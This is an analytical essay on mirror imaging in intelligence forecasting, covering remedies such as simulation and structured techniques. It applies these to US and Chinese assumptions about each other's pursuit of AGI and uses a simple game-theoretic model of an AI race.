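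Asking is much less useful when the other person has a reason to lie. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a leader is planning an attack. If leaders who are planning one deny it 95% of the time, and leaders who aren't deny it 99% of the time, a denial lowers the chance only to about 19%. Eyal and colleagues accept that people may lie or not know their own minds, and recommend asking in a situation where the person can answer honestly, but summit meetings are seldom like that. A leader may also be undecided, as Burns thought Putin was when Burns visited Moscow in November 2021.

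However, leaders often want foreign governments to know what they find intolerable, because they hope for concessions. They may exaggerate, but Sadat's public warnings in 1973 were a better guide to his aims than Israeli reasoning about what would be logical for Egypt. Diplomats can also ask leaders what they expect the diplomats' own government to do.

Spies and intercepted messages let a government learn a rival's views without asking. Leaders have less reason to deceive their own colleagues than foreigners, but they sometimes do, and a rival may plant false messages. Such information also goes out of date, as Israel found with Marwan's reports. The experiment with couples suggests that learning one of a leader's opinions may not help a government work out the others. A good source on what Putin wanted from Ukraine, for example, might know nothing about how strongly he expected Ukrainians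 to resist.

### Structured techniques have had few tests

US intelligence agencies have relied more heavily on structured analytic techniques since their failure over Iraq's weapons. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (RAND, 2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether these techniques improved analysis. The researchers interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in 2014 and found no agency that routinely measured the effects. In a separate survey of 80 analysts at one agency, a third said they never used the techniques.

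Supporters argue that if a technique designed to prevent a known mental error appears to do so, it should be useful. This is a reason to try the technique, but instructions to take another's perspective also seemed certain to work, and testing cast doubt on them.

The few earlier trials that Artner and colleagues list had mixed results. In a study published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing made analysts at military intelligence centers markedly more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another. In 2004 the research company Mitre tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts check each piece of evidence against every explanation and look for what would disprove each one. The method reduced the tendency to favor evidence for existing beliefs, but only among participants with no professional background in intelligence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported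 two experiments in which writing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Defenders of scenarios reply that agencies use them to describe possible futures, not to predict which one will happen.

Academic studies have found that appointing a devil's advocate does not necessarily make a group reexamine its assumptions, and sometimes leaves members more confident in their original view. People who have heard and rejected an objection may feel that they have tested their opinion. This could have happened in Israel in September 2023, though nobody has shown that it did.

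RAND also examined a small sample of reports from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the others, although some did not make their assumptions or logic clear. Artner and colleagues did not regard these findings as definitive. The review did not measure whether the reports' forecasts were correct, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for subjects that already had many possible outcomes. Still, considering more outcomes would have been useful in some of the earlier cases. For example, a report that seriously considered a limited Egyptian attack might have changed Israel's preparations, even if it rated the attack unlikely.

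None of these trials measured mirror imaging directly, and an analytic technique can fail to correct it. An analyst using competing hypotheses in September 1962 might have listed "Moscow expects a dangerous American reaction" as evidence against missiles in Cuba. The analyst could have applied the method correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion, because that entry was an assumption about what Moscow believed. Listing key assumptions suits the problem better, but only if someone recognizes the entry as an assumption.

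Small trials can also miss a modest benefit. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 37 independent forecasts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 31% to 62%, and about 360 to detect a rise from 31% to 41%. A checklist is unlikely to double accuracy, so experiments with a few dozen analysts will often give inconsistent results even if it helps a little. Agencies could run larger trials on old, little-known cases, with some analysts using a technique and others working as usual.

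### Language models as stand-ins for foreign leaders

Language models can play every party to a crisis many times over for little money, so they are an obvious substitute for student players. To judge how well they do this, researchers need to compare their choices with what real governments did. Comparing a model with human experts in a crisis game shows only whether the two behave alike. Experts who predicted the conflicts in Green's research without a formal method were right only about a third of the time, so a model could match such experts and still forecast poorly.

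Famous crises make bad tests because a model's training text probably includes their outcomes. Even if researchers change the names in the Cuban missile crisis, the model may still draw on accounts of how it ended. Green excluded participants who recognized a conflict, but researchers cannot be sure when a model is using such accounts. Better tests would use disputes that ended after the model's training cutoff, or obscure ones whose outcomes nobody has published.

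A researcher can look for American assumptions by running the same crisis several times and changing only the country the model represents. If a simulated Chinese official accepts the same risks for the same reasons as a simulated American one, the model may be giving both of them American assumptions. A difference would not show that the model portrays Chinese officials accurately, because it might be reproducing what foreigners write about China, much as the mock Kremlin staff that Kent ridiculed produced textbook Marxism. The researcher would still need to know what Chinese officials decided in similar cases, and preferably why.

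If a model's training text contains a mistaken belief about how Beijing weighs risk, the same mistake may appear in most of a thousand runs. Agreement among the runs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent opinions. Results for one model also may not apply to its successor. Until a model has passed a test against real decisions, analysts can more safely use it to suggest moves they had not considered than to estimate how likely each move is.

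### Which remedies deserve the most confidence

The strongest case is for getting information directly from or about the rival. Experiments support it, the reason it works is obvious, and it supplies the evidence about the rival that mirror imaging lacks. But the experimental evidence comes from cooperative couples, and the benefit shrinks as the rival has more reason to lie.

Simulated interaction has moderate support. It roughly doubled accuracy in Green's conflicts, a much larger gain than most changes to forecasting methods produce. However, the evidence on disputes between governments comes from a single case. The method is most promising when analysts know fairly well what each side wants and need to predict how the sides will respond to each other. If analysts don't know what the rival wants or believes, the role-players will have to invent it.

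Structured techniques may broaden the outcomes analysts consider, but there is little evidence that they improve forecasts. Merely telling analysts to think like the enemy has the least support. An agency with a few days before a forecast would probably gain more by having its analysts question a diplomat who had recently met the foreign leader than by asking them to imagine being that leader.

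## American assumptions about China's pursuit of AGI

In spring 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, held a discussion of AI competition with China. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) recounts that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked from the audience why the competition had not yet destabilized relations more. "If I were Xi Jinping", he said, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". The panel largely left the question unanswered.

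Krejsa's sentence opens the way Heuer warned that mirror imaging begins, but he made good use of it. He worked out what he would do in Xi's place, noticed that Beijing was calmer than he would have been, and asked why. Many Americans who argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks, stop once they have worked out what they would do in Xi's place.

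### The race argument

The reasoning common in Washington runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI may arrive soon.
2. The first country to have it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals lastingly.
3. China's leaders believe both of these things.
4. China is therefore racing to build AGI first.

Judging the claims about AGI's arrival and effects requires no knowledge of Beijing. Critics mostly dispute the idea that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and expects rivals to copy AGI as well. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) adds that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might not work. Believers can answer that an AI able to improve itself might extend a country's lead faster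 than rivals could catch up.

The claim about what China's leaders believe is different, because it concerns the minds of a few people in Beijing. Americans who find the danger obvious may assume that any competent government sees it too, much as analysts in 1962 assumed that Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Cuba. In *An anon asks the question*, the newsletter ChinaTalk observed that the whole race story "hinges on a crucial assumption" that China is also racing to build AGI.

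Even a government that believed everything in the argument might decide not to race. Let *b* be the chance, in its leaders' view, that the first AGI brings a decisive advantage, and *w* the amount by which a crash program would raise their chance of being first. If the advantage is worth *V* and the program costs *C*, the program is worthwhile when

*b* × *w* × *V* > *C*.

If *V* is ten times *C*, racing is worthwhile only when the product of *b* and *w* exceeds 10%. If American leaders put *b* at 50% and *w* at 40%, the product is 20%, so they race. Chinese leaders who agree about *w* but put *b* at 10% get 4% and stay out. They would also stay out if they put *b* at 50% but had so few chips that *w* was only 10%, which gives 5%. American leaders would see the same restraint in both cases, and in neither would it mean that Chinese leaders wanted power any less. But more chips would bring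 China into the race only if its leaders already believed in the prize.

### How the argument reached Washington

American fears began with real evidence. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was only a sales pitch.

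In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the officials behind the Biden administration's October 2022 controls on sales of advanced chips to China. ChatGPT came out the next month, and senior officials grew more worried about AGI. They increasingly heard that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever had it first a lasting lead. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, calls this "race to the bomb" logic in an essay reposted on Personal Learnings.

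Two essays from 2024 spread the argument further. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a group of allied democracies build powerful AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to do the same. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI. He was predicting that Beijing would change its mind, a more modest claim than saying it was already racing, but readers could easily miss the difference.

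That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The introduction to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* quotes the recommendation and observes that most experts did not think China was pursuing AGI. The original Manhattan Project may be a closer parallel than the commission intended. Fear of a German bomb helped start it, but by late 1944 American investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near building one.

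Officials under President Trump have disagreed about AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and his colleague David Sacks wanted to win by getting the world to use American technology. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that losing AI to China would be the end, according to an expert interviewed by Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI*. Thompson often hears people in AI safety argue that the United States could slow down only if China did, and that China won't. In September 2026 Amodei again described a Chinese lead as a grave danger, a claim that Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, considers "more asserted than demonstrated".

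Many of the people who made this argument stood to gain from it. Altman was asking for money, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that invoked China to oppose a California bill requiring safety tests. A September 2025 article in The Wire China argued that the real race was among American companies, which used fear of Chinese AGI to justify it. When commercial interest produced the belief, the error is motivated bias rather than mirror imaging. But officials with nothing to sell also came to believe the claim, and it could be true even if the people making it profited from it.

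It is also unclear how much American policy depends on what Beijing believes now. Someone who thinks AGI is near and would be decisive has a reason to restrict chip sales even if China's leaders are not yet interested in AGI, since those leaders could change their minds. But the case against slowing American AI development would be much weaker if China were not racing to build AGI.

### Plans built around adoption

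Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI, but wanted a general-purpose technology that would improve many industries and public services. The central policy is the "AI+" initiative, which the State Council set out in detail in August 2025. It promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government, and Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

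Chinese leaders still talk about AI as an economic tool. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), an official commentary on Xi's opening speech at a July 2026 AI conference in Shanghai, describes AI as a new engine of economic growth that should become a trusted human tool and stay safe and controllable. The commentary does not mention AGI. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in Chinese policy and practice is that AI is something like electricity.

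In the five-year plan it adopted in March 2026, China said it would "explore development paths" for AGI. According to Transformer, this wording suggests that the drafters had not committed to any approach. The plan also called for orderly construction of computing centers. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) explains that local governments had been rushing to build data centers without enough regard for power supplies or demand, and that Beijing wanted to stop the waste. A government that expected a decisive contest within a few years would probably have put up with some waste. However, central control over where computing capacity goes would also help Beijing concentrate it later if it chose to.

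*China is running multiple AI races*, Chan's commentary for Brookings, describes companies that mostly compete to make models cheaper to run, get people to use them and build them into physical products. Chinese developers reduce the number of chips a model needs by activating only part of it for each piece of text or by storing its numbers less precisely. They give many models away to attract users. The robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Alibaba, one of China's biggest investors in AI, plans to spend about $53 billion on it over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026.

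Chan attributes this pattern partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital, so we can't tell from the spending figures alone what Chinese leaders believe. The published plans are also weak evidence, because a government secretly racing towards AGI would still want AI in its factories. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing is racing, that a racing government would have a 90% chance of publishing adoption plans like these, and that one that was not racing would certainly publish them. Reading the plans should then lower the analyst's estimate only to 47% (0.45/0.95).

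### What Chinese labs and local governments want

The leaders of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, devoted to that goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate aim. In January 2026 Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu held a summit called AGI-Next, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

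It is harder to say whether the government shares this aim. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in autumn 2025, makes the fullest argument that it does and lists many official programs. The Beijing city government and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city announced measures to pool computing power and explore "new paths" to AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year action plan for general AI and offered subsidies to the winners of a competition that drew more than 300 teams. Shanghai started its own program in April 2025. The same month, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, that China had to seize the initiative in AI.

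This evidence shows that some Chinese officials know about AGI and care about it, but it is weaker evidence of a national race to build it. The Chinese term translated as AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a provincial program with that name may aim for models with many uses rather than models that match the human mind. The term is also fashionable. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. Qian recommends asking what people mean by AGI, and whom they mean by China, before asking how seriously China takes AGI.

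The Jamestown article sometimes neglects both questions. It assumes that Xi's 2018 call for breakthroughs at the frontier of AI presupposed an ambition to build AGI, although Xi did not use the term. By that standard, almost any speech in favor of basic research would be evidence of the same ambition. The article also presents Wu's remark about superintelligence as a sign of what the Party thinks. As Jervis observed, governments tend to overestimate how unified their rivals are, and nobody in Washington would treat a statement by Altman as American policy. Even the 2017 plan can be read two ways. Jamestown sees its line about general AI models and theory as the start of a national goal, but Chan notes that the drafters mentioned the subject once, in passing.

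William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang have used better evidence. They study Chinese science through Chinese-language sources at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* drew on hundreds of papers and found that many credible Chinese scholars were trying to reproduce reasoning, creativity, common sense and even awareness in machines. It concluded that China was moving towards broadly capable AI as a matter of state policy. Research papers are harder to dismiss than slogans, since scientists spent years on the work. But they are better evidence of what scientists want to study, and can get money for, than of what Xi thinks AGI would do to the balance of power.

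CSET also replied to Eric Schmidt and the retired general Jack Shanahan, who had praised China for concentrating on useful applications while American companies chased AGI. CSET agreed that the American approach was too narrow but argued that China had "by no means de-emphasized" its own pursuit of AGI. Besides large language models, the state was supporting brain-inspired research, brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes how the city exposes AI to real-world problems as a step towards general AI.

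If these scientists are right about embodied AI, factory robots are both a commercial product and a way to reach AGI, which makes the evidence from China's plans harder to interpret. Most American companies expect to reach AGI by training ever larger models on ever more chips. Americans who deny that China is racing to build AGI can also be mirror imaging. If they conclude that China isn't trying because it has fewer enormous data centers, they are assuming that China would pursue AGI the way American companies do.

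In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian, who also wrote about the AGI Bar, fears that neither China nor the United States will recognize what the other is building. China has a strong robotics industry but few advanced chips, and its scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge gradually from machines that learn from the physical world. The United States has plenty of chips, and Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. But if an analyst counts every Chinese robot as a step towards AGI, no evidence can disprove the theory that China is pursuing it. One of Johnston's objections to early writing on strategic culture was that its claims were also impossible to disprove.

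### How far AGI has moved up Beijing's list

In the CNAS report of August 2026, Jacob Stokes considered four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concluded that the truth was probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities. But unlike in Silicon Valley, it was "not the North Star" for people working on AI in China, and it might never be.

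This account is more plausible than either simple answer because it allows Liang and Xi to want different things and to change their minds. Evidence about China also goes out of date quickly. When ChinaTalk staged its debate between a skeptic and someone who believed that China was racing, it thought the skeptic had the stronger case. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and it described AI as one of many technologies they cared about. In Thompson's September 2026 article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace still says that Xi sees AI mainly as a way to improve other industries, but he now calls AI "far and away" the technology that China's leaders care about most.

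The Party's main theoretical journal, Qiushi, has also changed its language. In May 2026 it published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), in which the head of a state research institute described faster AI development as a strategic question for the country. According to jacquesthibs, the journal warned in mid-November that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language about such a danger to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Later that month, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) described AI as improving quickly and autonomously, with a highly uncertain future, and said it must remain under human control.

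These articles suggest that at least some people close to the leadership now take the idea of very powerful AI seriously. They do not show that anyone expects the country that builds it first to dominate the world. An official who thinks AI might escape human control could see this as a reason not to hurry. Some readers took the November warning as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart.

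Misjudging Beijing's aims could have serious consequences. Stokes advised the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China got it first. Preparing for an unlikely event can be sensible, but officials who already assumed that China was racing might treat an ordinary advance in robotics as grounds to act.

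### Different beliefs, too few chips or concealment

China's leaders may say less about AGI than Americans expect because they have different beliefs about it. Sheehan says that Americans fit every new result into a story about how close AGI is, while Chinese leaders judge each result without assuming that AGI is near. Graham Webster of Stanford University told Transformer that he rarely found the American "epic, messianic narrative" in Chinese discussions of AI.

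The best evidence for this explanation is that Beijing restricted imports of the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, to protect its own chipmakers after the United States relaxed its controls on sales to China. In spring 2026, Graylin cited remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that China had not yet bought any. Leaders who expected AGI within two or three years, and thought that everything depended on it, would probably have bought the chips. For example, an analyst might start with a 50% estimate that China is racing to build AGI, and think that a racing government would have a 20% chance of refusing the chips, compared with 60% for any other government. The refusal would then lower the analyst's estimate to 25%.

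But Beijing had reason to fear that Washington would cut off the supply again. Leaders who expected the 2030s to be the decisive years might sensibly accept slower progress now in return for a chip industry that nobody could take away. Chan denied that policymakers were aiming for AGI, but in the same testimony he described a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make China largely self-sufficient in semiconductors. The refusal therefore suggests more strongly that Beijing does not expect AGI very soon than that Beijing does not want it.

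The shortage of chips limits Chinese companies. Chan says that startups in particular lack computing power and capital, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) calls the constraint real, although companies have found ways around it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that a strategy of spreading AI through industry suits a country with strong manufacturing and plenty of specialized data. The shortage may also have influenced beliefs about AGI, since people who cannot build the biggest models have a reason to look for another route to it. But the shortage does not explain well why the leadership turned down chips it could have bought.

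Despite the shortage, the gap between Chinese and American models is small. Graylin puts it at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. Chan, more cautiously, testified that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by "several months or more". These estimates cover released models, and the companies may have better unreleased ones.

A country can stay within a few months of the leader by following it, so the small gap between American and Chinese AI does not prove that China is racing. Chinese companies learn from published research, and American companies accuse several of them of training on the outputs of American models. Chan thinks this explains only part of their progress, because they have also made discoveries of their own. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics believes that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously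 than most observers do, but says they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work. If following costs much less and leaves China only a few months behind, a crash program gains little, even for a government that wants AGI. That reasoning fails if self-improving AI can make a lead of a few months permanent, so if China has chosen to follow, that is some evidence that Beijing doubts it can.

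The last possibility is that China is racing to build AGI in secret. The Soviet Union concealed a huge germ weapons program for two decades, so nobody should dismiss the idea. But Chinese companies publish many of their best models along with detailed technical reports, which would make a secret lead harder to protect. Company leaders told the Asia Society's visitors in the summer of 2026 that the government was not pressing them to stop publishing, though it was reportedly considering limits on exports of advanced models. Transformer found no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state project would need. The local programs on Jamestown's list are public, so they are evidence of ambition but not of concealment. Treating the absence of a visible project as a sign of a hidden one would repeat Team B's mistake about submarine detection.

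On present evidence, different beliefs and a shortage of chips together explain Beijing's stance on AGI better than concealment does. Chinese leaders seem to doubt that AGI is both close and decisive, and the Chinese companies that do want it cannot afford to spend as much as American companies do.

### Two opposite mistakes

An American who says that China must be racing to build AGI because the United States would in its place is mirror imaging. Altman went further in 2017 by describing an actual project, and that claim needs evidence that the project exists. China might still be racing, since its leaders want the country to lead in AI, several of its best companies want AGI, and its officials read what Americans write about it.

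Saying that the Chinese are a practical people who care only about factories and phones exaggerates how much they differ from Americans. The Wire China reported in 2026 that two powerful new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, had shocked people who thought Chinese labs were not working at the frontier. The article blamed analysts who had taken Beijing's interest in economic growth as proof that China was "not AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that AGI is coming and matters enormously.

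Some Chinese writers encourage this view of their country. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, contrasts China's pragmatic path with American speculation about AGI. That contrast flatters China, and Johnston's study of the Ming dynasty is a reason to compare such descriptions with what the government does. China may not even be better at putting AI to use. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a 2024 survey in which 83% of Chinese organizations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. But Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States.

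Apart from internal documents, the most informative evidence would be what Beijing does as chips become easier to get. If a shortage has been holding it back, it should put much of the new supply into training the largest possible models, perhaps by pooling chips in one or two favored labs. If its leaders don't share American beliefs about AGI, most of the new chips should go to running AI services for factories, hospitals and consumers, and the government should keep protecting domestic chipmakers even when that slows its best labs. A hidden program would leave a large and growing gap between the number of chips China makes or imports and the number analysts can find in known data centers. A sudden end to the release of models and research would also suggest a race, but less strongly, because companies might stop for commercial reasons or the government might fear misuse. Internal documents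 that gave a date for AGI, or described what China would do with a lead, would be stronger evidence than any of these signs because they would show what the leaders believe, not only what they have the resources to do.

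## Chinese assumptions about America's pursuit of AGI, and how two misreadings interact

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai writes that the United States has been systematically laying the groundwork for AGI since 2016. His essay appears in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, which a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing published in June 2026. Lu's evidence is a list of official American documents, starting with a 2016 report from the Obama White House. But that report endorsed the view that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on policy at the time.

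The Jamestown Foundation made much the same mistake about China when it treated Xi's call for breakthroughs in AI as a sign that he wanted AGI. Translation may explain part of Lu's claim, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. If Lu meant that Washington has long supported general-purpose AI, the claim is reasonable.

### Containment and dominance

China's leaders usually describe American technology policy as containment. In March 2023 Xi told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were practicing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua center's deputy director, makes a milder version of this argument in the collection. Xiao writes that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions, and that Washington increasingly justifies export controls, investment restrictions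 and technology alliances on national security grounds.

A Chinese analyst doesn't need mirror imaging to conclude that the United States wants lasting dominance, because American officials have said much of this themselves. In September 2022, weeks before the first broad controls on chip sales to China, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the president's introduction set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance."

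Even relaxing export controls could look hostile. When Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of a weaker chip in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack." The *Financial Times* later reported that Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting and that regulators had discouraged companies from buying the chip. Such remarks give Beijing another reason to refuse American chips, whatever it thinks about AGI.

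American officials have often described the controls as narrow measures to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. They may believe this and assume that Beijing believes it too. That would be a mistake like the one American analysts made about Soviet fears in 1983, when they assumed that a rival saw their country as they did. Suppose a Chinese analyst starts with a 50% chance that Washington wants to hold back China's whole economy. The analyst thinks a government with that aim would have a 90% chance of restricting the chips, and one worried only about the Chinese military would have a 60% chance. After seeing the controls, the analyst's estimate would rise only to 60% (0.45/0.75). Speeches about dominance are probably stronger evidence of the broader aim than the controls are.

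### Do Chinese analysts project their own system?

A Chinese official might assume that American AI companies take orders from the US government. Chinese law requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence work, and large private companies have Communist Party committees. Someone used to this arrangement could find it hard to believe that an American AI company might refuse its government.

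Lu avoids this mistake. He writes that the American government mainly plans, funds basic research and regulates safety, while a few large companies do most of the technical work. He considers dependence on so few companies a weakness, because it could commit the country to a single technical path.

A less obvious kind of projection may explain why Lu sees one strategy running through three presidencies. He lists a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure and links it to Stargate, a huge data center project. But President Biden signed that order a week before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at Trump's White House. In July 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order in a new one on data centers, which Lu lists as a later step in the same effort. Chinese policy is more continuous. Lu writes that all Chinese AI policy since 2017 has centered on the framework of that year's national plan, and he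 may expect American documents to build on one another in the same way.

However, Jervis found that governments generally see their rivals as more unified than they are, so Lu could have made this error without thinking of China. There was also some real continuity, since both presidents restricted chip exports and wanted more data centers.

American technology companies appear to work closely with the government when it suits them and resist it when it does not. Some of their ties could support the belief that the laboratories serve the state. In June 2025 the US Army made executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir officers in its reserve, and the next month the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly called the chip controls a failure, which the head of an obedient state company would be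 unlikely to do.

The collection is good evidence of what Chinese scholars are willing to tell foreigners. The contributors wrote in English, and the center that published their work has spent years holding talks with Americans, so they had reason to stress common interests. Security officials in Beijing may be more suspicious of the United States.

### A bubble, sales talk or a trap

Some Chinese business leaders have been more skeptical than fearful. In March 2025 Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said he saw "the beginning of some kind of bubble" in data center construction and worried about companies building without customers. He cited American spending figures, and many American investors had the same worry, though he may also have been thinking of the data centers that local governments in China had built without enough demand. Chinese business leaders disagree about the risk, even within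 Alibaba. That November its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said he did not expect an AI bubble to be much of a problem for the next three years.

There is also some basis for the view that American talk of AGI is mostly a sales pitch. Altman told intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while asking them for money. The Chinese writer Di came close to this view by contrasting Chinese pragmatism with American speculation. But a company can exaggerate to raise money and still mean to build what it describes. An official in Beijing who dismissed the American push as a bubble or a sales pitch would underestimate it, much as Americans underestimated Chinese companies when they concluded that those companies cared only about applications.

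Chinese suspicion of safety proposals is older than the current talks. In October 2023 China proposed principles for governing AI that opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development. At the first talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their industry. They had grounds for suspicion, because some of the Americans who warn most about AI's dangers, including Amodei, also want to deny China advanced chips.

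EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI when he met other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026. Xi asked the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep it under human control. If Washington were using safety rules to hold China back, Trump should have asked for more of them. An American who suspected that safety talk was a way to slow a competitor down could now accuse China of it.

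### When each side expects the other to race

These readings matter because each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Two states each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. A state gains *b* = 2 if it alone races and takes the lead, loses *L* = 10 if only its rival does, and gets 0 if both make the same choice. Whenever a state races, it also loses *c* = 4 to account for the risk of disaster. The table shows one state's total payoff.

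| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −10 |
| State races | −2 | −4 |

Let *p* be the chance, in the state's view, that its rival will race. On average it gets (1 − *p*)*b* − *c* by racing and −*pL* by holding back. It should therefore race when

(1 − *p*)*b* + *pL* > *c*.

With these numbers, a state races whenever *p* is above 25%. If it were sure its rival would hold back, it would hold back too, because the prize of 2 is not worth the risk of 4, so its only reason to race is fear of being left behind.

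Suppose that officials in one capital ask what they would do in the rival's place, decide that they would race, and set *p* at 80%. They would expect to lose 3.6 on average by racing and 8 by holding back, so they would race. Now suppose that officials who have the same aims and fear the same disaster studied the rival and set *p* at 20%. They would expect to lose 2.4 by racing and 2 by holding back, so they would hold back.

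If both governments set *p* at 80% by imagining themselves in the other's place, both race and each loses 4, although both could have had 0. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that its estimate was right. The forecast came true partly because both governments acted on it, so neither is likely to find out that its reasoning was poor.

A mistake by one government can be enough to make both race. Suppose Washington sets *p* at 80% and builds enormous data centers, while Beijing starts at 20%. If Beijing thinks a government that is racing is twice as likely to build them as one that is not, its estimate rises to 33%, which is above the threshold, and China races too. Americans who see the data centers as ordinary business investments might not realize that building them gave Beijing a reason to change its mind, and would probably take China's new program as proof that it had meant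 to race all along.

Qi Haotian, who wrote the collection's essay on military AI, describes a similar process in which each side often sees the other's new deployments as pressure and responds with equal or greater spending, so both may "win the race but lose security."

### Projecting restraint

A government that prefers to hold back can also assume too easily that its rival prefers the same. Suppose it sets *p*, the chance that its rival races, at 10% when the true chance is 60%. It holds back and loses 6 on average, when it would have lost 3.2 by racing. Americans had some experience of this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated.

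In that example, a state loses 2.8 through misplaced trust. A state that makes the opposite error, racing because it set *p* at 80% when the true chance was 20%, loses only 0.4 more than if it had held back. This seems to support the people in Washington who would rather race needlessly than be caught unprepared.

But that comparison depends on the assumption that the rival has already decided. If the rival can see the state start racing and will then certainly join, the state loses 4 by racing and an average of 2 by holding back, so the needless race leaves it 2 worse off. That is close to the loss from misplaced trust. Richard Perle's argument for building more weapons when in doubt depended on the same assumption.

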